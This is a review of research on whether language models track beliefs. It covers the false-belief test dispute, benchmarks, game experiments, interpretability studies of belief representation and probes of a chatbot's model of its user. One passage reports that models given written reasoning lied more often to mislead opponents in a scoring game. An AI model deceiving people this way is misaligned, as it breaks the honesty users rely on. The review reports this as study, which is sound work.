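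Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to written facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They trained a language model on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts. When each expert had only 20% of the facts right but their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. They also identified two ways a model can outperform its sources without relying on a vote among them. If experts write mostly about what they know, the text on each topic leans towards the better-informed answer, even where other writers share a misconception. A model may also combine facts that no single expert knew together. In all of these cases, the model can improve on its sources by learning about the subject, without working out which expert wrote what.

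### How much of the player a chess imitator needs

A rating describes a player only coarsely, and a model can imitate a player more accurately with more information about how that person plays. According to *Matilda*, adapting the original Maia to one player raised its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that player's games. A later method, Maia4All, starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games.

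None of these systems needed to model what a player believes, partly because both chess players see the entire board, so neither is in the position of Sally in the false-belief task. A player can still overlook a threat, and in that sense be mistaken about the position. But a predictor can estimate how likely this is from the position and the player's strength, without representing what the player thinks is on the board.

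## False-belief tests and the dispute over what they show

Stories often depend on what a character has missed, and false-belief tasks test whether a system takes this into account. Language models began to pass these tasks around 2022, and researchers have disagreed since then about what passing shows. Passing is evidence only about how a model handles characters, not about how it handles authors or users.

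### The bag of popcorn

The dispute began in February 2023 with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, a preprint by Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford. Kosinski gave several models forty false-belief tasks. A 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, which he compared to the performance of children aged three and a half. A January 2022 version solved 70%, which he compared to that of six-year-olds.

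In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. When the story continued "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. After Sam opened the bag and looked inside, GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. In another task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 predicted that John would look in the basket. Kosinski argued from these results that either the models have theory of mind or the tests that psychologists use on children do not measure it.

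The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He changed details in the popcorn and cat stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief, but GPT-3.5 still attributed it to the character.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
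| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes the friend | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks it is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | John thinks it is where he left it | 97% |
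| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is where John left it | 99% |

The answers also depended on wording that should not matter. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 switched from chocolate to popcorn when the sentence was about what Sam loves eating instead of what she believes. Ullman at first reported chocolate here too, but later found that an extra space in his prompt had changed the answer.

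Ullman did not think a high average score could outweigh such failures. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers, not that it is 99% of the way to learning multiplication.

Kosinski then made the test much stricter in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). Each of the forty tasks had eight scenarios: the false-belief story, three controls in which the character's belief is true, and the same four with the contents and label (or the two locations) swapped. In the popcorn controls, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds. A model answered two questions about each scenario and failed the task if any of its sixteen answers was wrong. Someone guessing between two words for each answer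 would pass a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

Under these rules, GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and older models solved none. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, again the level of six-year-olds. The early scores therefore overstated what those models could do, although a model that failed a task under the new rules may still have answered its false-belief question correctly. GPT-4 also passed a task similar to one of Ullman's alterations. After the cousin's call, it predicted 99.6% of the time that Sam would say "popcorn".

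All these scores come from models that developers have long since replaced, and they are now interesting mainly for the arguments they started.

### Rules that give the right answer

Kosinski suggested that the ability emerged without anyone building it in. Human writing is full of characters with different beliefs, so a model trained to predict it does better if it tracks each character's beliefs separately. However, a simpler rule, like the blunder tally in the first section, might give the same answers.

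A very crude rule, answering with the place where the object started, correctly predicts that John will look in the basket. But it wrongly predicts the same for Mark, who took the cat out himself, and GPT-3.5 made this mistake. The rule also fails Kosinski-style controls in which the character sees the object being moved.

A better rule is that people look for an object where they last saw it. To apply it, a system has to record who was in the room at each step, and the rule then gives the right answer for both John and Mark. It fails if John learns of the move by telephone. Whether the rule counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of taste. It requires a separate record for each character, which is much of what people mean by tracking beliefs. That record is enough for most false-belief stories, but it covers only what the character saw, not what they heard or worked out.

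A model might fail the transparent-bag test for more than one reason. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, take the sudden jump in scores as a sign that developers had trained or engineered newer models to solve such tasks. Such training would lead a model to attribute a false belief in any story with the familiar structure, so they propose using a transparent container to detect it. But a model might also fail because it does not infer from "transparent" that Sam can see the popcorn, in which case it would be reasoning correctly from a wrong idea of what she saw.

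Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by changing the transparent-container story a little at a time. They concluded that models often failed because the models did not make ordinary inferences, such as that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, stating the inference in the story removed many of the errors. This counts against the idea that the story's structure alone determined the answer, because the structure had not changed. It is weaker evidence that the models understood beliefs, since stating that Sam recognises the popcorn nearly gives away what she believes.

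A lack of common sense about the physical world also cannot explain all of Ullman's results. It might explain GPT-3.5's errors with the transparent containers, the cat on the basket and perhaps the label Sam can't read. But it doesn't explain the errors when a trusted friend tells Sam what is in the bag, or when the question is about the man who moved the cat, because neither item requires physical knowledge that the model lacks. On those items, GPT-3.5 looks much more like a system that has learned how such stories usually end.

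### Wider tests and what they measure

In 2024 Natalie Shapira and colleagues asked whether models had theory of mind or were like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. They stress-tested the models and found that performance was brittle on adversarial versions of social reasoning tasks.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did as well as or better than people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did badly on faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2 did better than people on the faux pas test.

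The faux pas test overrated LLaMA2 and underrated GPT. LLaMA2's advantage disappeared when the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. The model may have tended to say that people don't know things, which is usually correct in stories about people who offend others unknowingly. GPT scored low because it avoided committing to a conclusion, not because it failed to infer one.

A model may also have memorised the answers if a test was in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Keller and Eisenmann report this objection to the study by Strachan and colleagues, which reused many existing tasks. They also describe new tasks on which GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. To guard against contamination, Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write the scenarios in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before September.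 This rules out memorised answers to those stories, but the models had surely read others like them. Pang and colleagues therefore ask for tests with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects.

New wording does not always lower a model's score. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote their own questions about nested beliefs, of the form "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and exceeded it on sixth-order questions. Few people can hold six levels in mind at once, so the human score on those questions may reflect limited memory as much as understanding of minds.

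Contamination and shortcuts both affect construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability its name suggests. A test can be valid for children but not for models, and Ullman used this point to avoid choosing between Kosinski's two options. People judge a mind partly by the process behind its behaviour. They ignore a recorded "have a nice day" triggered by a sensor, though the same words from a shop assistant deserve a reply. Children have read far less than a language model, and we have reason to think they are built differently, so passing a test can be good evidence that a child has the ability but poor evidence that a model does.

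The argument is sound but limited, because it could be used to doubt any model, however well it performed. It needs evidence about the process the model uses. Hu, Sosa and Ullman later reviewed the conflicting results in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) and acknowledged that models can succeed on many tasks designed for people, including tasks well beyond false belief.

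### How much text alone can teach

The most direct evidence on whether imitating text is enough comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 of these models from five families. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were further trained to follow instructions.

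The researchers used twelve stories, each in sixteen versions. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is out or while he is there. The last sentence breaks off before naming the place where David looks for the wine or thinks it is, as in David "thinks the wine is in the". The versions also differed in which place they mentioned first and which they mentioned last. Each version mentioned both places twice, so counting mentions would not help. For each of the 192 passages, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places. They also had answers from 613 people, who each completed one passage.

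In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the probabilities shifted reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The average model chose the right place 56.4% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The best model reached 74.5%, and people reached 82.7%.

Model size was the only one of three factors that reliably predicted accuracy. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 points higher on average, whereas neither the amount of training text nor instruction training made a clear difference. This trend does not justify predicting that larger models will reach the human score, because the best models had 13 billion parameters, and several models with around 70 billion scored no higher than 73.4% in a supplementary test.

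Trott and colleagues also asked how much of people's behaviour the models could account for. For every model, they could predict people's answers much better from the model's probabilities and whether the character saw the move than from the probabilities alone. If people answered from the same word statistics that a model learns, the added fact would not have improved the prediction. People's answers also differed more between the two conditions than any model's did.

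The best model's probabilities accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages. The study does not give a single percentage for how much of human sensitivity to knowledge comes from text, because the 26% also reflects every other influence on the answers. Nor could the figure have reached 100%, since the study had only about three human answers per passage and some of the variation must be chance.

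A second effect shows what text statistics alone can produce. Both people and models chose the outdated place more often when the sentence said the character "thinks" the object is somewhere than when it said he "looks" there. The human effect fell in the middle of the models' range. Writers often say that someone "thinks" something when it may be false, and a model can learn this from the contexts in which the word appears, but to work out what David missed, it has to combine several events in a particular story.

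The leading model, OLMo 2 13B, offers the most telling evidence on whether imitation is enough. Its base version did about as well as its instruction-trained versions, so it had gained most of its sensitivity to what characters know from predicting text. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, even found that later training tended to reduce accuracy on harder theory-of-mind tasks, although it improved reading comprehension.

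The remaining gap does not rule out learning the rest from text, because the sample leaves out the strongest commercial models and the tested models had to complete the sentence at once, without first reasoning in writing. Stronger models now answer such questions almost perfectly, but they have also had much more training of other kinds, so their success does not show that imitation alone would have been enough.

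### Correct answers with wrong beliefs attached

Suppose Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob has left. Asking where Bob will look for the ball tests one belief. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) had models write down all the relevant beliefs in a story, including beliefs about beliefs. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but also record that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob doesn't know about the move, so he should expect Alice to think the ball is still in the box.

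The benchmark has 895 stories and 22,343 beliefs. Its main score, F1, combines the share of a model's listed beliefs that are correct with the share of the reference beliefs that the model found. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 61.6 out of 100, and answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Scores on the two tasks were only loosely related. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but answered only 54% of the questions correctly, the lowest of the nine models compared.

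Models were better at listing the facts of a story than at assigning them to the right characters. When the researchers gave them the beliefs to label, among the hardest judgments was whether a belief was private, shared or public, with accuracy between 56% and 75%. In some stories, a model answered every question correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened in their absence. This is strong evidence that a model can answer correctly without a correct account of who knows what.

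The score of 61.6 is not the share of beliefs that a model understands. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and it had scored only 72.9 against lists by human annotators. GPT-5 decided which beliefs matched, and replacing it with a more lenient judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points. Listing beliefs is also an unusual task, and a model could use a belief correctly but leave it off the list. This is one reason the next section looks inside the network.

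### Predicting someone and adapting to them

Matthew Riemer and colleagues made a different objection in their 2025 paper "Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models". Most benchmarks test whether a model can predict another agent's behavior, but in social life people usually need to adapt to that behavior. A player of rock-paper-scissors may correctly predict that her opponent will play rock again and still not play paper. As evidence, Riemer and colleagues reported that language models did much worse when they had to apply theory of mind in a repeated game.

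*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from two such games, with 2,099 model runs and 251 people. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models and people played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked the player's choices and accounted for how its own choices affected what the player expected.

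On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned 0.545 on average and GPT-5 earned 0.533, not a significant difference. DeepSeek earned 0.359 and GPT-4.1 0.371. Both shirked in at least 95% of rounds, which is a poor strategy against an employer that notices habits.

The researchers then told the weaker models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. This raised DeepSeek to 0.502 and GPT-4.1 to 0.556, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse, yet both earned more than before, so higher earnings alone don't show that a model had started to model its opponent. DeepSeek had gone from almost never changing its choice to changing it in 39% of rounds, and some of the improvement probably came from being harder to predict.

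GPT-5 did better still in a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, against programs that reasoned to three different depths. It outscored people against all of them and did best against the deepest reasoner, where people did slightly worse. The conditions favoured GPT-5 because its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. The programs also followed fixed rules, which a system can learn to beat without thinking of its opponent as a mind. Even so, GPT-5 adapted to its opponents as well as predicting them, so the broad form of Riemer's objection fails for at least one model.

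### Acting on what others know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) gives the clearest picture of which failures remain. It tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a game that scores choices instead of descriptions. The model reads about players who enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. It then learns which player must name a container's contents, and it can tell someone something, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and a correct answer earns the player's team one point.

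To play well, the model should tell a teammate about a change only if the teammate missed it, give opponents no true information, and ask questions when its own knowledge may be out of date. Ten people found the game manageable, which suggests that the tasks make sense, but they were recruited from AI alignment chat groups and don't represent the general public.

The results depended heavily on whether a model could reason in writing before it acted. Without written reasoning, every model older than GPT-5 performed at chance, while the newest models reached human level at judging what others knew but not at judging what they themselves didn't know. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at everything.

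Ackerman ran two control experiments on models that had at least partly succeeded without written reasoning. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. The other kept the story but had the model answer a question about someone's knowledge instead of choosing an action.

| What the model has to judge | Acting on the story | Acting on a list | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
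| Whether a teammate knows | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether a teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Whether a player is a teammate or an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% | Not tested |
| Whether its own knowledge is out of date | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |

(The question in the second row asked what a teammate with a false belief thought was in the container, much as in the Sally-Anne task. Always choosing the same action would score 50%.)

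The models could therefore state a false belief almost without error, yet they often failed to act on the difference between true and false beliefs. The list shows that they understood the rules and the rewards. Ackerman concludes that they track beliefs poorly in the form needed to act on them. A more charitable explanation is that acting takes more steps. Before it writes a word, the model has to work out the belief, compare it with the facts and decide whether speaking is worthwhile. Written reasoning helped a lot, which fits this explanation.

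Another of Ackerman's tests provides some evidence against mere pattern matching. Extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect on the models that played without written reasoning. The models made more mistakes when a character's knowledge changed more often, as when someone moves an object away and then back while that character is absent. A system that relied only on superficial features of the story would have less reason to make more mistakes in just those cases.

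Leading models thus no longer have serious trouble with direct questions about a character's false belief, the subject of the original dispute. Many of them still struggle to act on such beliefs without time to reason, and none could recognise their own ignorance in that condition. This last task is different, however, because the game's story describes the changes a teammate misses while out of the room but omits those the model's own character misses. The model therefore has to suspect an event it has not read about.

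Written reasoning also made models better at lying. They more often gave up the half point to mislead an opponent who had the right answer, and kept quiet when the opponent was already wrong. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones, and Ackerman suggests this may be because the companies changed how they train a model's character.

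## How language models keep track of what characters believe

Researchers can look inside a model to check whether it represents a character's belief separately from the facts, and whether its answer depends on that representation. A test score alone doesn't establish either.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether Mistral-7B's internal activity encodes what is true in a story and what a character believes. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk with or without Noor seeing. The researchers followed each story with a statement about its events, such as what the pitcher contains, and trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes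 on most heads could not predict whether the protagonist would believe it, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers could, with over 80% accuracy.

Next, they steered the model's activations towards those typical of false statements that the character believes. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while a random change to the activations left it at 33%. When Noor's belief was true, accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%. A general push towards the outdated answer could cause that rise only if the model already responded differently to the two versions. The experiment therefore shows that these activations affect the model's answers, but not how the model works out what Noor believes.

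### From story to answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how language models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compute answers to questions about what characters in a story believe. In one of the paper's two-character stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains.

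Each of the model's 80 layers updates a set of activations for every token. Some of these activations encode what Prakash and colleagues call ordering IDs, which record whether a character, container or drink was the first or second of its kind to appear. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.

The model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which binds the three together. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies the same two labels to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". Attention then finds the drink whose stored labels match, but retrieves only its label, "second drink". Another search uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

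Each search is called a lookback, and it works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half pinned to the coat and the other kept by the owner. The question supplies one half, called the pointer, and the matching half, called the address, is stored in the story. The information the search retrieves is called the payload.

| Layers | Token | Information the activations carry |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" | Second character, second container |
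| 33–38 | "coffee" | Both of those labels, plus "second drink" |
| 34–52 | Final colon | "Second drink" |
| After 56 | Final colon | "Coffee" |

A model processes a story before it reaches the question, with no indication of which facts will matter. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why training favours lookbacks, since labelling information for later retrieval is more useful than trying to answer every possible question in advance.

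### Swapping activations between two stories

The evidence for these steps comes from causal mediation. The researchers run the model on two stories, copy the activations at one place from the second run into the first, and see how the answer changes. They alter nothing else in the first run, so any change in the answer must come from the copied activations.

In the second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with another drink. The question is still about Carla and the cup, so the right answer is "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second. Suppose the researchers copy the activations at the final colon from the second story into the first. If those activations already contain the answer, the model should output "tea". If they contain only the label "first drink", it should output "beer", which is the first drink in the first story but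 the wrong answer for both stories.

Copying activations from any layer between 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying them after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The "beer" result is strong evidence for the account, because a model that only carried the answer forward would not be expected to produce it.

Another swap tested the binding step. The two stories contained the same characters, containers and drinks, but their sentences came in a different order. The researchers replaced the activations at "beer" with those from the story in which beer came second, and did the reverse for "coffee". This changed the words' labels but not their positions. When the researchers made the swap at layers 33 to 38, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer".

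### What one character can see

The model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains, because nothing indicates that he saw Carla fill it. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer becomes "coffee". According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels the sentence about who can see whom, and a third lookback uses this label to bring information about Carla into the answer about Bob.

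The researchers tested this by copying activations from a story where Bob could see into one where he could not. Copying those for the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying those for the question changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither copy alone changed the answer, but copying both worked at every layer from 10 onward. This would be expected if the sentence and the question held matching pieces of information that the model uses together. The researchers could not establish what the lookback retrieves, though blocking attention between sentences suggested that it is Carla's ordering ID.

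The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, both trained to follow instructions. But the stories test only a limited form of belief tracking, because no question requires the model to attribute a false belief to a character. Nobody refills a container, so a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only from what they do or observe. And since the researchers studied only stories that the model answered correctly, the results do not explain its mistakes.

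Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on stories like Noor's to include false beliefs. The changes occurred at layers similar to those in the Bob and Carla stories, but different directions in the activations carried the labels. They call this evidence preliminary.

### One slot for belief and reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (July 2026) gave models short texts in which a character's belief conflicts with fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then completed "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". They varied the order of the first two sentences, so always repeating the last colour would not work. The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

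The researchers first looked for a small set of directions in the activations at the colour word that controlled the answer. Copying that part of the activations from a text about a green cup should make the model answer "green". They found a set that did this for questions about Anna's belief, but it also controlled the answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of the effect it had on the belief answers. The same directions hold the colour in both cases, without marking it as a belief or a fact.

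A probe alone would have been misleading here. In one Qwen model, a linear probe on the same colour words distinguished beliefs from facts perfectly, but the slot that controlled the answer did not contain that information.

The separation depended on activations at the end of the question, which the researchers call a router. They took the activations along a few directions from a separate text about someone's belief, such as that a bowl is green, and copied them into "The cup is", which the models usually completed with "red". The answer changed to "blue", Anna's colour, and never to "green", so the copied activations determined whose version the models reported but did not supply the colour. A different set of directions switched answers from belief to reality. Both switches worked every time in all three model families, and neither set of directions was very effective at producing the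 other switch.

This kind of search can find directions that control an answer but that the model does not normally use. To test for this, Steele and colleagues removed each router from ordinary runs. In OLMo 2, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions, while removing random directions had almost no effect. However, a secondary check failed in the Qwen models. Adding the belief router to a question that already asked about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers.

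In other texts, the model had to infer what a character believed. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Changing whom Carol saw changed the colour Qwen2.5-7B attributed to her in 99% of cases. The model used largely the same slot for these inferred beliefs as for stated ones.

Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this task, mostly by favouring the last colour mentioned, while three with 7 billion solved it. The difference is partly due to prompting, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also solved the task when given four worked examples. Even with those examples, it did not keep Anna's belief separate from a fact that contradicted it.

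Most of these experiments used base models, and the slot in Qwen2.5-7B was essentially the same before and after instruction training. These results are the most direct evidence so far that learning to predict text can give a model a mechanism for separating what a character believes from what is true.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Steele and colleagues also tested models on nested beliefs. Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time before instruction training and 94% after. Yet the base model scored almost 100% when the prompt guided it through the two steps, so it had the ability but did not use it without that guidance.

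Nested beliefs used the same slot as simple beliefs but a separate router. Each of these findings comes from a single model, and the researchers treat them as preliminary.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers questions with up to five levels of nested belief, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. In its stories, a different event determines the belief at each level, although a question with fewer levels sometimes happens to have the same answer. Without extended reasoning, even GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92% at one level to 32.5% at four.

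To find out why models fail, researchers blocked attention to one paragraph at a time in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When an answer was correct, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question typically cut the answer's probability by a factor of more than 100,000. But many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. For these answers, hiding that paragraph made almost no difference, and hiding the one that settled the shorter question usually had the largest effect. In these cases, the models had retrieved real evidence about someone's belief, but for the wrong chain of people.

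### Whether the two accounts agree

Steele and colleagues present their account as an extension of the lookback account. On their reading, a lookback infers Carol's belief from what she saw and puts it in the slot, and the router then selects that belief over the facts. A stated belief goes into the slot without having to be inferred.

The two accounts are compatible, but nobody has yet shown that their parts connect. Changing whom Carol saw shows that the answer depends on visibility, but doesn't identify the activations responsible. Steele and colleagues think the router may correspond to the pointer in a lookback, and say that confirming this would require testing attention directly. The studies also use different tasks. In one, the model picks out the right character and container, while in the other it chooses between a belief and a fact. The closest they come to sharing a model is Qwen2.5-14B,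 which one group studied after instruction training and the other before.

In both accounts, the model retrieves the value when it reaches the question, so it doesn't need to keep a finished list of each character's beliefs. This may be one reason models can answer a question about a story correctly and still make mistakes when writing out everyone's beliefs.

### Machinery that serves other tasks

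None of this machinery is specific to minds, since a model also has to bind names to things to answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied such lists in nine models and found that order of appearance works well as a label only when the list is short. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, each with three bound items, order of appearance accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour. The models also relied on the words themselves and on direct pointers to the answer. Ordering IDs are therefore unlikely to fully explain how a model keeps track of a large cast in a novel. Even with three characters, none of the models that Prakash and colleagues tested could consistently keep track of who saw whom.

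The slot and router also have other uses. A companion paper by the same authors, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), used texts in which a cup has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. Directions that controlled one of these contexts largely controlled the others, and the same was true of belief. However, this evidence comes from the same three small models that failed the task about Carol, so models that track beliefs well may be organised differently.

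People may use the same machinery to handle beliefs and paintings, which would weaken the argument that a system that does so has no particular grasp of minds. The companion paper draws on Gilles Fauconnier's theory of language, in which a single operation sets up a "mental space" for what someone believes, what a picture shows or what used to be true. If he is right about people, sharing machinery does not set models apart from them. But his theory is about language, and Steele and colleagues offer their results only as evidence about models. Zhu and colleagues cite neuroscience that suggests people handle beliefs separately, including single neurons that carry information about other people's beliefs.

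Unlike a painting, a belief can also lead someone to act. In the texts about Anna, the model only has to name a colour, so they do not test whether it connects her belief with what she will do. Anna, Bob and Carla are also all characters, and these experiments did not test whether the model represents anything about the person who wrote the story or typed the question.

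## Probes for a language model's picture of its user

A chatbot has to infer who its user is from what they ask and how they write. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such inferences in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta. They built a display that showed users, as they chatted, what the model's activations suggested about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

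The researchers needed conversations labelled with these traits to train linear probes, but could not find suitable real ones. They therefore had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations, instructing them, for example, to make the conversation reflect that the user was male.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For the reading probes, they added "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message, replacing "age" when testing for another trait, and used the activations at the end of that phrase. The control probes, intended for steering, used the activations at the end of the user's own message. On conversations held back from training, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the trait, and the control probes 91% to 96%.

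The researchers then steered the model by pushing its activations towards opposite values of each trait. For each trait they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and had GPT-4 match the two steered answers to the two values. GPT-4 succeeded 93% to 100% of the time when they steered with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes, where guessing would succeed half the time. Steering sometimes changed the content of an answer as well as its style. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

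In a trial with 19 real users, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Showing every user as an adult woman with a college education would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. The display showed one man as female, and the model kept suggesting dresses to him, so the probe apparently reflected the model's picture of him accurately even though that picture was wrong.

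### What the words give away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how much of a probe's score someone could obtain without the model. The floor is the best score achievable from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the fraction of it that a probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

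As a baseline that used no language model, Garg trained a classifier on counts of the words, pairs of words and short strings of characters in Chen and colleagues' conversations.

| Trait | Floor from word and character counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

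Every reading probe scores within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the floor. For gender, the reading probe recovers (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25 of the headroom, or 0.27 using unrounded scores. This assumes a ceiling of 1, because Garg could not estimate the real one. If the ceiling were 0.95, the fraction would be two-thirds. The fraction is unstable when the headroom is this small, so Garg relies on comparing the scores directly.

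A chatbot can learn about a stranger only from their text, but a probe's success at predicting a trait from the chatbot's activations doesn't show that the chatbot inferred it. The probe also learns from thousands of labelled conversations. If the activations merely record which words appeared, the probe can learn for itself which words go with which trait, and its score will look the same as if the model had inferred the trait.

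Some of the word patterns the classifier learned were specific to how GPT-3.5 writes users with the trait. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

Chen and colleagues argued that their probes picked up more than the raw text, because accuracy rose in deeper layers. But the probes read the activations at a single token, and information from the rest of the conversation reaches that token only as successive layers copy it there. Accuracy should therefore rise with depth even if the model copies words and infers nothing. Karvonen's probes for chess skill also became more accurate with depth when the network was random.

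Garg does not conclude that the model lacks a picture of its user. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations to display each trait, so high accuracy on them cannot establish a user model or rule one out. A proper test would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the trait. Probes do not always score poorly by this method. Published probes for the locations of places around the world recovered 70% of the headroom in a small Llama-2 model and 77% in a large one.

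### How far steering answers the objection

The control probes were worse than word counts at reading the traits, but they steered the model better than the reading probes did. A direction can evidently affect a model's output without being the best one for reading a trait. Garg's method does not test whether the model uses the information.

Steering shows that a direction affects the model's answers, but the direction may not represent the user. The conversations GPT-3.5 wrote for female users probably differed from the others in topic as well as in the user's gender. Steering towards those topics could make the model mention dresses, and GPT-4 would correctly match the answer to "female". The Hawaii answer is harder to explain this way, because the topic stayed the same while a factual claim changed. But it is a single example, and steering towards talk of tight budgets in general might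 also have produced it.

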